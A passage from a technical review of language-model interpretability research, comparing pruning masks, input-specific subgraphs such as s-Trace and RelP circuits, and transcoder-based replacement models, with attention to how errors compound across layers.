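Larger parts brought little further benefit. Even a grouping that mixed attention and FFN matrices reached 12.1, so Wagner and colleagues conclude that a part must contain a nonlinear function but need not follow the model's natural divisions. The disadvantage of fitting single matrices also shrank in larger models. In Qwen2.5-72B, the two approaches gave perplexities of 5.96 and 5.86.

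This is the clearest evidence from pruning that good local scores don't guarantee that the whole model works well. The local errors were about the same size, so the difference must come from how they combined. Knittel and Pfister choose each neuron's list separately, much as the weaker method fits each matrix separately. Lists might work at a lower share if they were chosen together, so that one neuron's errors offset another's. The result for the 72-billion-parameter model suggests that large models may gain less from choosing lists this way.

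Refitting makes a pruned model less useful for explaining the original, though. Deleting the smallest weights raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B to 5,975, while Wanda raised it to only 16.0. After refitting, the two versions reached 10.2 and 9.6, respectively. If such different choices end up almost equally good, a refitted model's success is weak evidence that the surviving connections were the important ones in the original model.

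### Neurons that tolerate missing weights badly

Removing weights degrades some neurons far more than others. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in the FFN blocks of several models. They recorded the dot product of each neuron's weights with its input over many tokens. For most neurons, these values roughly followed a bell curve, but a small group in every FFN block had very irregular distributions.

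To rank the neurons, they rescaled each distribution to the same mean and spread and computed its Wasserstein distance from a bell curve. This is the average distance the values would have to move to match the curve. A typical neuron in Llama-2-7B scored 0.05 and an irregular one 0.52. They call the highest-scoring neurons Wasserstein neurons.

These neurons also tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. The inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1) are close together relative to their length, but a neuron with weights (0, 5) outputs 5 for one and −5 for the other. Small errors in such a neuron's weights or inputs can obscure a difference that later layers use.

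Sawmya and colleagues then pruned only 3% of the neurons in each FFN block of Llama-3-8B. Pruning the Wasserstein neurons did much more damage than pruning random ones, and more than pruning those with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. The model's performance collapsed when they removed at least 95% of the Wasserstein neurons' weights, but not when they did the same to random neurons.

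As a neuron loses weights, its output varies less and the distribution of that output becomes more like a bell curve. In a Wasserstein neuron, this both weakens the signal and erases the distribution's unusual shape. Masks could well have a similar effect, but it would not show up in a layer's average correlation because so few neurons would be affected.

Leaving the Wasserstein neurons intact raised perplexity in Llama-2-7B when the total number of deleted weights stayed the same. At 70% removal, pruning all neurons equally gave a perplexity of 12.7, while leaving the top 3% whole gave 14.7 because the other 97% had to lose more weights.

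Wasserstein neurons benefited most from keeping a different set of weights for each kind of input. Sawmya and colleagues sorted the inputs into 16 groups and pruned a separate copy of the weights for each. With 90% of the weights removed, this improved one irregular neuron in Llama-2-7B by 77% and a typical one by 18%. The 16 copies take up more memory, so the method doesn't shorten the neuron's full description. But the result suggests that a neuron can need few weights for any one kind of text but many for all text together. Knittel and Pfister likewise expect that lists that depend on the input could be shorter than theirs.

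### Sudden collapse from a handful of units

Damage can also depend on which units are removed together. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found small groups of units whose joint removal destroys a model's ability to produce language. Removing just three units from a 72-billion-parameter model reduced its scores on all seven tasks to zero. The collapse was less extreme in one 32-billion-parameter model, where removing a larger group of 45 units raised perplexity from 7 to about 100.

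The change was usually abrupt. In a Llama model with one billion parameters and four critical units, disabling any three of the units raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, while disabling all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

Most critical units were on the output side of FFN blocks, where the block writes back to the stream. Disabling units on the input side, where Knittel and Pfister apply their masks, did far less damage. The masks therefore don't remove the critical units directly, although errors in many masked neurons could still reach those units.

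Qin and colleagues also used zero ablation. If a critical unit mostly supplies a large, nearly constant value, replacing its output with the average might do little harm, even though setting it to zero does a lot. They repeated the test at three levels of numerical precision and got almost the same results, so rounding is an unlikely cause, but large constant values could still be one. Mean ablation of the same units would be a better check.

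### Why an equal share may be the wrong choice

The pruning results suggest that some neurons should have longer input lists than others, but not that those neurons should keep every input. If neurons keep 10% of their inputs on average, giving 3% of neurons complete lists would leave 7.2% for the others, which is already inside the transition range for GPT-2 Small. Letting the same 3% of neurons keep 30% of their inputs would leave the others 9.4%.

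Longer lists in early layers would also add few connections overall, because neurons there have fewer upstream components. The first three layers of GPT-2 Small contain only about 5% of all direct connections into FFN neurons, so keeping 20% of those connections instead of 10% would raise the overall share kept from 10% to 10.5%.

Wasserstein neurons may not be the ones that need longer lists. A neuron that is sensitive to losing weights might still depend on only a few upstream components, if those components carry the difference between its similar inputs. Comparing each neuron's Wasserstein distance with its score on the single-neuron test would show whether the two kinds of sensitivity are correlated. The all-layer test should then determine the list lengths, because Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues found that the effects of pruning interact across layers, and the critical units show that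 one-at-a-time measurements can badly underestimate a joint loss.

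## Subgraphs cut out for one input or one task

A fixed mask has to keep every input a neuron needs on any text. A subgraph chosen for one prompt or one narrow task can be much smaller, because it can leave out everything that prompt or task doesn't use. Several studies from 2026 choose subgraphs this way and ablate everything outside them, often in every layer at once, so that errors propagate as they do in the all-layer test.

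### Tracing one prediction back from the output

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) introduce s-Trace. For a given input, this method looks for the subgraph of a chosen size s whose next-token prediction is closest to the full model's.

The method first represents the model's run on that input as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one token position, just before or after a block, and the edges into a node are the vectors that add up to it. A residual edge carries the existing stream forward. An FFN edge carries the output of a whole FFN block at one position. An attention edge carries what one head moves from one token to another. For an input of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the graph has 5,022,103 edges. Of these, 5,012,800 are attention edges, because each head has a separate edge for every pair of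 tokens it can connect. The rest are 6,202 residual edges and 3,101 FFN edges.

Each edge's importance score is then the L1 norm of its vector (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) divided by the sum of the L1 norms for all edges into the same node. If a node receives a residual vector with a norm of 60 and an FFN output with a norm of 20, the edges score 0.75 and 0.25. Computing all the scores takes one forward pass.

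The search starts at the last token's final node, with the edges into that node as candidates. It moves the highest-scoring candidate into the trace, adds the edges that enter its source node as new candidates, and repeats until the trace has s edges. Each score measures how much an edge contributes to the node it enters, regardless of how much that node affects the output, so the trace only approximates the best subgraph.

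Finally, Kervadec and colleagues run the model again with every edge outside the trace set to zero. They compare the two predictions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |P(v) − P′(v)|

Suppose the full model gives "is" 0.6, "was" 0.3 and "has" 0.1, while the trace gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2. They chose this measure over KL divergence because errors on very unlikely tokens can dominate KL.

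### How much of the graph a prediction needs

They applied the method at 26 trace sizes to ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 40 words each. Traces with about 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token, and traces with 1% recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Recovering more than 60% of the mass took roughly ten times as many edges.

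These percentages depend heavily on attention, which accounts for over 99% of the graph. In Qwen3-14B-Base, a trace with 0.1% of the edges consists of about 50% attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% FFN edges. In the 100-token example, a trace with the same proportions would contain about 1,000 FFN edges, which is a third of all FFN edges, but only one in 2,000 attention edges. For a 50-token input, which is closer to the passages in the experiment, the trace would contain about a sixth of the FFN edges.

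The scoring also favours this mixture, because the search tends to pick residual and FFN edges early regardless of how the model uses them. A node after an FFN block has only two incoming edges, so at least one must score 0.5 or more. A node after an attention block can have 3,201 incoming edges in the 100-token example, so most must have tiny scores.

Kervadec and colleagues compared the scores with a random baseline that takes residual and FFN edges first and otherwise chooses at random. s-Trace had a lower error at every size, so preferring those two kinds of edge doesn't fully explain its success. They also did the reverse, zeroing the attention and FFN edges inside the trace and leaving the rest of the model intact. This did little damage for traces below 0.01% of the graph but caused very large errors above that size. The selected edges are therefore both important as a group and sufficient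 for part of the prediction.

One weakness of the experiment is that it uses zero ablation, which can push the stream outside its normal range. A gentler version gave similar results. It removed attention edges before the head normalised its weights, which let the remaining weights grow. Kervadec and colleagues left replacing values with averages, rather than zeros, to future work. This might well produce smaller traces, since a trace would no longer have to include edges that supply only a constant.

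Some inputs need more of the graph than others, as measured by the area under each input's curve of error against trace size. The area was larger when the model's prediction was more uncertain, with an average correlation of 0.22 across models, and when the most likely token was rare, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.45 in absolute value. These correlations are modest, and the first may be partly an artifact of the measure. A trace has to get only one word right if the model puts 98% of its probability on that word, but it has to match a hundred words if the probability is spread over that many. The same inputs tended to need more of the graph in different models, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models.

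### A different ranking gave a much smaller subgraph

In *Sparse or Dense?*, an earlier version of the work dated February 2026, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) concluded that language models generally use dense computation. They tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on passages of about 20 words, and error fell roughly linearly as traces grew. In OLMo2-7B, which appears in both versions, traces containing 30% of the graph recovered at most the top 20% of the probability mass.

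The main change was probably to the score. The earlier version ranked edges by raw L1 norm and kept those above a threshold. Suppose an early FFN block adds a vector of norm 2 to a stream of norm 4, while a late block adds one of norm 10 to a stream of norm 200. By raw norm, the late block scores five times as high. After normalisation, the early block scores 0.33 and the late one 0.05. Since the stream usually grows with depth, a raw threshold tends to remove early contributions that matter a great deal where they occur.

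The inputs and most of the models also changed, so the score may not explain the whole difference. But a new selection method seems to have cut the estimate for the same kind of graph at least 30-fold. A trace size is therefore an upper bound on what a prediction needs, like the shares that Knittel and Pfister report. A better ranking could lower it again.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

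Arora and colleagues select individual neurons for a task instead of edges for an input. They build their sentences from four templates. One example is "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". Their measure is the score Llama 3.1 8B gives the correct verb minus the score it gives the incorrect one.

They rank neurons with relevance patching (RelP), which compares two versions of a sentence, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. A neuron's score is the change in its activation multiplied by the slope of the verb preference with respect to that activation. If the activation is 5 in one version and 1 in the other, and the slope is 0.2, the score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

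RelP calculates the slope by treating attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants for that input. A single backward pass through this simplified model scores every neuron. Llama's gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two values. If the values are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its slope gives 12 twice, for a total of 24, although the product is 12. RelP halves the slopes so that the contributions add up to the product. The evaluation uses the original model.

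The circuit of about 200 neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness with all other FFN neurons, in every layer, fixed at their averages. It was also nearly perfect on completeness, which tests whether the preference for the correct verb disappears when only the circuit is ablated. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so 200 is less than 0.01% of the roughly 2.3 million candidates in a five-token prompt. Attention blocks apparently keep running in both tests.

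The narrow task makes such a small circuit possible. If the averages come from the task's own sentences, as the paper's notation suggests, they preserve everything those sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next. The circuit then has to supply only whether the subject is singular or plural, and the metric depends on only two words. A mask that has to work on all text can't rely on its averages for this kind of shared information.

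### Restricting connections is harder than restricting neurons

Arora and colleagues also tested which connections the circuit needs. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the connections between them and kept the strongest. With 10% of these connections, faithfulness was a little over 80%, lower than it was with 200 neurons and all their connections.

Keeping a neuron makes its true activation available to every later part of the model, while keeping an edge makes it available to only one later neuron. Suppose neuron A feeds B strongly, and C and D weakly. A circuit that keeps all four neurons preserves all three connections without listing them. If an edge circuit keeps only the A-to-B connection, then C and D receive A's average activation and pass the resulting errors on. Keeping 200 neurons can preserve up to 19,900 connections between them.

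The edge test is therefore more like a neuron-specific mask, and its lists are short. A thousand neurons form about 500,000 pairs, so keeping 10% would leave an average of 50 inputs per neuron. (The paper gives the 10% as about 100,000 edges, which would make it 100 inputs.) A person could read a list of that length, unlike the thousands of inputs that a last-layer neuron keeps in Knittel and Pfister's masks. But these lists cover only one grammatical contrast, preserve only about 80% of the preference, and come from a small, preselected pool. The kept edges make up fewer than one in a million of all pairs of FFN neurons in different layers of the model.

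A circuit for a single prompt can be easier to read. When Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons. Of these, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the groups influence the answer in the expected way, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons are enough to produce it.

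### Neuron groups that recur across prompts

Shilov and colleagues searched for reusable groups of neurons without choosing a task first. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated influence on the predicted token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

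A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers. Each test sets neurons to zero at the last token position and measures the KL divergence from the original prediction:

- Necessity: ablating the community causes a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: ablating all FFN neurons in the chosen layers, apart from a few that are important on many prompts, also causes at least 0.7.
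- Sufficiency: keeping the community and those few neurons, while ablating the rest of the chosen layers, causes no more than 0.2.

The layer test matters because a community could otherwise seem sufficient when the chosen layers hardly affect the prediction at all.

The communities explained at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least four layers on 8.7% and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7%. As a control in a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled groups still covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones, so some of the coverage may come from a few influential neurons, or from trying many groups and sets of layers on each prompt.

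These tests disrupt the model much less than masking every layer does. All other layers and everything at earlier token positions stay intact, so the rest of the model can supply correct inputs and perhaps repair errors. The drop from 10.3% to 3.3% would be expected if errors accumulate over more layers, but groups that span twelve layers may also be rarer. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

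Most of the covered prompts involve fairly routine behaviour. In an automated classification of the communities found at one clustering setting, common phrases accounted for 31% of covered prompts, formatting and the suppression of particular words for about 20% each, and retrieval and computation for 3%. This could mean that harder predictions use more neurons, but the method also finds frequent behaviour more easily and misses behaviour that depends on neurons at several token positions.

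### What the percentages count

The studies count different units and replace the missing parts in different ways.

| Study | Unit counted | Selected for | Replacement | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knittel and Pfister | Inputs to each FFN neuron | All text | Average | 5% to 25% where targeted lists lose their advantage |
| Kervadec and colleagues | Edges between token states | One input | Zero | 0.1% for the top token, 1% for 40–60% of the probability mass |
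| Arora and colleagues, neurons | Neurons at token positions | One task | Average | About 200 for near-perfect faithfulness |
| Arora and colleagues, edges | Connections among 1,000 selected neurons | One task | Average | 10% for just over 80% faithfulness |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons in selected layers | Prompts with a shared behaviour | Zero | At most 128, on 10.3% of prompts |

A trace of 0.1% is a share of the graph's edges, while a mask of 10% is a share of each neuron's inputs. If every FFN neuron in a model keeps only 10% of its inputs, all of the FFN blocks still run, so the model still has 100% of the edges in the s-Trace graph. A single FFN edge in Llama 3.1 8B contains 14,336 neurons, each of which reads everything that remains in the stream. A trace with 1,000 FFN edges would therefore include about 14 million neuron activations, with no limit on each neuron's inputs. So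 a small trace can include neurons that have many inputs, and a prediction can need most of the graph even if each neuron has few.

### What choosing by input buys and what it gives up

Suppose 1,000 of a neuron's inputs each matter on some text, but only 20 matter on any one prompt. A fixed list needs all 1,000, while a list chosen for the prompt needs 20. The saving depends on how much the useful inputs change from one text to another. Kervadec and colleagues compared the heads and blocks used for random pairs of inputs at the 0.1% size. About half of the components used for either input were used for both (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5), so two of these small traces, if equal in size, share about two thirds of their components.

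Shared components can still have different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced what makes attention heads attend to particular tokens. The test sentences described two people going somewhere and one giving something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear clusters based on the order of the names. Both clusters used the same head to copy the answer, but the head received different signals. When the recipient's name came second in the opening pair, the signal marked the second item in a pair. In the other order, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the clusters followed the wording of the sentence instead. A fixed list of inputs for such a head would have to include those used in every version.

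Explanations chosen for one kind of prompt also transfer poorly. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four standard tasks, changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. Across three models, only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

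Selecting a circuit on a wider range of prompts can restore some of this generality, sometimes without making the circuit larger. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and compared circuits that each contained 5% of Llama 3.1 8B's edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
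| Objects in boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as the specialised circuits on their own tasks. This is encouraging for fixed masks, but two simple tasks represent little of the variety in text. The mixed circuit also seems to combine two mechanisms rather than reveal one that serves both tasks, since 98% of its edges came from one or both of the specialised circuits. Similarly, a fixed input list may contain everything a neuron needs without showing which inputs work together on a given token.

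Choosing what to keep for each input also requires running the full model on that input first. A trace can help explain a prediction afterwards, but it can't be used to work out what the model will do with a new prompt. Knittel and Pfister instead fixed their masks in advance and tested them on new text.

If the selection method uses the model's answer, the mask can supply part of that answer. Suppose one constant contribution promotes "is", another promotes "are", and the two normally cancel. A mask chosen for a sentence with a singular subject could drop the second contribution and get "is" right without using the subject. Making the subject plural while keeping the same mask would expose the error. A mask that is fixed across inputs can't encode the difference between the two sentences.

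## Models rebuilt from sparse parts in every layer

A neuron's input list can be long because the model really uses many inputs, or because the neurons on the list are the wrong units. A feature such as "French" that is spread over fifty neurons would take up only one entry if a single unit represented it. Many researchers therefore train such units and replace a model's FFN blocks with them. The new blocks only approximate the old ones, so when every layer is rebuilt, errors from earlier blocks carry into later ones, as they do when every neuron is masked.

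### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse stand-in for one FFN block. It reads the block's input x and learns to predict the block's output y:

a = f(W₁ x)

predicted y = W₂ a

Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and f sets all but a few of them to zero on any one token. Every active feature adds its own output vector, as a neuron would. A transcoder usually has far more features than the block has neurons. A sparse autoencoder has the same parts but reconstructs an activation from itself, so it can describe a block's output without showing how the block computed it.

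In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the FFN outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted FFN output of layer 5 is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1 to 5. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used this design because models often amplify the same feature in one layer after another. For a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for Copenhagen's counterpart, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. This shortens the explanation, but the rebuilt model may compute the answer differently from the original model.

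Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features, of which 235 were active, had an error of 21.7%.

### Replacing every block at once

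A replacement model is a copy of the original in which transcoders replace the FFN blocks. In the full version, attention runs as usual and every block takes its input from the rebuilt model's own residual stream. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, this copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. These prompts were harder than average, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Barez and colleagues give the result as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection, without mentioning this filter.

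Part of the difficulty is that the transcoder learns from the original model's activations but has to run on altered ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) separates this effect from the others with three kinds of test:

- Single-layer: replace one FFN block and leave the rest of the model unmodified.
- Clean-input: replace all FFN blocks, but let each read the stream from the original model.
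- Error-propagating: replace all FFN blocks and let each read the altered stream.

If each replacement reproduced its block perfectly, the three scores would be similar. Compared with the single-layer test, the clean-input test adds the new errors of all the other blocks. The error-propagating test then adds inherited errors. The clean-input test is essentially the run missing from Knittel and Pfister's mask experiment. The 50% figure comes from an error-propagating test alone, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from propagation.

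The training objective also matters, because squared error counts deviations in every direction equally, while later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore measure reconstruction, the error in each layer's output, separately from replacement, the divergence between the whole models' predictions. Transcoders did worse on replacement than corrected native neurons, even though their reconstruction error fell between those of two corrected versions. This comparison favours the neurons, because the corrections were trained partly on the final predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* addresses this imbalance in its own comparison by also training transcoders on the model's final predictions.

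### An exact match on one prompt

Because the full replacement is so imperfect, Ameisen and colleagues study a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors Z that normalise the stream, and the output of every FFN block. The local model keeps the recorded attention patterns and factors fixed. At every layer and token, it also adds an error term:

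error term = original FFN output − transcoder output

On this prompt, every activation and the final prediction now match the original exactly because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the error terms account for whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

This exact match doesn't show that the transcoders are good, because the error term supplies whatever they miss. Suppose an FFN block outputs 10 and its transcoder predicts 7. The error term is then 3, which brings the total to 10. A useless transcoder that always predicted 0 would match just as well, with an error term of 10. The two differ only when the input changes, because the error terms stay fixed. If the block's true output rises to 16 and the first transcoder's prediction rises to 9, the local model gives 9 + 3 = 12 with the first transcoder and 0 + 10 = 10 with the useless one.

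Freezing attention also leaves attention itself unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, many models predict "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graph for such a prompt traced the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but couldn't show why the model attended to it. The all-layer masks don't explain attention either, but they let it respond to the altered stream.

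### How far a predicted effect travels

The local model makes testable predictions, for example that suppressing one feature will weaken a second, which will weaken a third. Ameisen and colleagues tested pairs of features on 20 prompts by ablating the earlier feature in the original model and measuring the change in the later one. The predicted influence and the actual change had a rank correlation of 0.72, so the local model orders effects by size fairly well, but this measure doesn't show whether the predicted sizes are right.

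In a stricter test, they made the same change in both models and compared the resulting deviations layer by layer. One layer later, the two deviations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the local model's effect seems to start at about the right size but in a somewhat wrong direction.

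After that, the discrepancies compounded, as they can when masks that work one at a time are combined. The direction became gradually less accurate over the following layers, while the size could become catastrophically wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause. If a change doubles the length of the original model's stream, normalisation divides the stream by twice as much before the next block. The local model keeps dividing by the old number, so the next block receives the full increase.

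Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often in the full replacement model, but their perturbation results were slightly worse. Closer agreement on unchanged text therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions of how the model responds to a change. Ordinary transcoders were similarly accurate in direction. Their squared error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster over several layers, perhaps because their features form longer chains.

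### What the error terms contain

Error terms influence later features but have no inputs of their own in the graph, so an explanation can't be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing computation "dark matter" and attribute part of it to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. The problem is worse on unusual text. In one example, someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

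Even modest error terms can leave much of a long chain of influence unexplained. If they supply a fifth of the input to every node, 64% (0.8²) of the influence is still explained after tracing back two steps, and 41% after four. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, features accounted for 80% of the inputs to important nodes with a cross-layer transcoder and 78% with an ordinary one. But on a score that rewards complete explanations, the cross-layer version reached 0.61 and the ordinary one 0.37. The cross-layer version's shorter chains are a likely reason for its higher score.

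In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured how much error terms contributed to feature activations in FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model. Its early blocks process text and image information in separate streams. For features in the image stream, earlier features supplied 46% of the activation that the graphs were built to explain, and error terms supplied 30%. Some of that 30% came from cutting the graph short rather than from errors in the transcoders. For features in the text stream, earlier features supplied 84%. The text transcoders were also far more accurate, with normalised errors of 0.001 to 0.011, against 0.04 to 0.30 for the image transcoders.

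Circuits built from sparse autoencoders also have error terms, and Shi and colleagues report that removing the ones for the residual stream severely disrupts the model. This makes sense because an autoencoder on the stream has to reproduce everything that earlier layers have written to it, while a transcoder's error affects only one block's contribution.

These results show that error terms carry information the model needs, but not what that information is. Some of it may be rare concepts that have no feature of their own. The model may also build some features over several layers, so that a half-finished feature matches nothing a transcoder has learned. A larger transcoder would help with rare concepts but might do little for half-finished features.

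### Where cascades hold up

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how errors build up as more layers are replaced. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Its image encoder is a 12-layer transformer that cuts a picture into patches and treats each one as a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the model classifies the image from this token's final state.

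They replaced the FFN blocks from a starting layer through the last with transcoders, and each transcoder read the residual stream as altered by the ones before it. The table gives classification accuracy for the version of CLIP with larger patches.

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100, class token only | CIFAR-100, all tokens | ImageNet-100, class token only | ImageNet-100, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
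| None | 61.7% | 61.7% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 61.4% | 61.2% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 61.9% | 62.1% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 61.7% | 54.8% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 61.7% | 51.1% | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Replacing the last five layers did not measurably reduce accuracy, but replacing all twelve for every token lowered it by more than ten percentage points on both image datasets. On CIFAR-100, replacing them for only the patch tokens lowered accuracy just as much, so the harmful errors must come from those tokens.

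Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the class token is robust because it draws on features from many layers, so an error in any one layer matters less. A simpler explanation is that the class token is only one of 50 tokens, and attention can still supply it with nearly correct information when the other 49 keep their original FFN blocks. Replacing a single patch token in every layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

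The good results for late layers also need care, because replacing them is an easier test even if the transcoders are no more accurate there. The model uses only the class token to classify the image, so an error in a patch token's last FFN block can't affect the classification. An error one block earlier has only one attention step in which to reach the class token.

How well transcoders reconstructed each layer on average was a poor guide to the result of a full cascade. In the version of CLIP with smaller patches, two kinds of cross-layer transcoder each explained about 93.7% of the variance in the FFN outputs on CIFAR-100. With all layers and tokens replaced, the model's accuracy was 62.5% with one kind and 58.8% with the other, compared with 66.0% for the original model. In the full cascades where Chatzoudis and colleagues compared them, cross-layer transcoders did slightly worse than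 ordinary ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the opposite for next-token agreement.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also keeps the original computation intact alongside its replacements. The adapters approximate only the difference between the FFN blocks of a base model and those of a version trained to reason, so their errors affect only a correction to the base computation. Divergence from the reasoning model fell steadily as fewer layers used adapters. The paper concludes that internal errors don't accumulate beyond what the final output reflects, meaning that later adapters don't hide the errors of earlier ones. But divergence would also rise with the number of replaced layers if errors accumulated, so this result doesn't rule out accumulation.

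Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 FFN blocks at once in FLUX.1 schnell, those of the text and image streams in each of the first 16 layers, and used no error terms. The model creates a picture in four steps, each starting from the previous step's result, so errors can build up across both layers and steps. Over 512 prompts, the final internal representations of the original and rebuilt models had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. The rebuilt model's pictures kept the composition, objects and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

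Whether this counts as success depends on the standard. A picture can still be acceptable with a changed texture, but a language model's prediction may depend on one small difference between two likely words. The 41 original layers after the rebuilt ones could also have corrected some of the errors.

The same work shows how tiny errors can grow. Mazur and colleagues built local versions that should match the original exactly except for rounding. When they used one in only the last of the four steps, the mean squared difference in the final representation was about 0.00008. When they used one in only the first step, it was 0.025, over 300 times as large, even though the original model ran the other three steps. They attribute the increase to those later steps amplifying the rounding error.

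In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement in language models. They rebuilt four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from ordinary transcoders. The rebuilt models had the same most likely next token as the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, and the KL divergence averaged less than 0.003.

These prompts were much narrower than those of Ameisen and colleagues. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks, so the percentages correspond to 146 to 148 matches out of 150. Every prompt ended partway through a structured answer, and in one task the only options were to add, update, delete or keep a memory. Mao and colleagues don't specify whether the rebuilt models included error terms in this test. If error terms were included, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed, and the few mismatches could be rounding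 errors. If not, the result suggests that transcoders can work together when the next token is tightly constrained. Either explanation is consistent with 50% agreement on varied text where the original model was unsure.

Tokens that are easy to predict can raise agreement even between models that compute differently. In the adapter experiments, the base model agreed with the reasoning model on about 61% of next tokens without any adapters.

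### Features that read only a few others

Transcoders make few features active on any one token, but they don't limit how many earlier features each one depends on. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes an attempt to add that limit in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. Its author trained cross-layer transcoders for the FFN blocks and sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, along with a mask on the connections between their features:

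feature = f( Σ mask × connection strength × earlier feature )

Each mask entry is 0 or 1 and is the same for every text, as in Knittel and Pfister's masks on native neurons. But here training determines the connections and adjusts the features to suit them. Training also penalizes the number of connections, which favors short lists. Every feature can also take the original token embeddings as direct input.

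The author trained the same features in two modes. In the ordinary mode, the features took the original model's activations as input, while in the sparse mode they took only the earlier features that their masks allowed. Training only in the sparse mode would have given later layers badly corrupted inputs at first, and it might have produced a model that computed the right activations in a different way from the original.

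The reconstruction error fell as features gained more connections. To isolate the error added by the new design, the author subtracted the error of standard transcoders that read correct inputs. This excess error fell at first but levelled off above zero, because small errors build up from layer to layer even when every connection is present. Adding connections can't help past that point, because the features lack the part of the stream that no earlier feature captured.

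One remedy would be to pass on the earlier layers' error terms as extra inputs. The author warns that training might then push useful information into those terms, where later features could use it but no one could interpret it. Stopping training from adjusting the error terms for this purpose might prevent that.

The experiment is too preliminary to settle whether sparse connections can work. Many features never became active, and even the standard versions reconstructed the model poorly. Some of the lists were also long. A feature that responded to capitalised words after "of" had 169 earlier features on its list, most of which seemed to detect "of" in slightly different contexts. A single general "of" feature might have replaced most of them. Overly specific units can therefore lengthen a list, as can neurons that each carry part of a concept.

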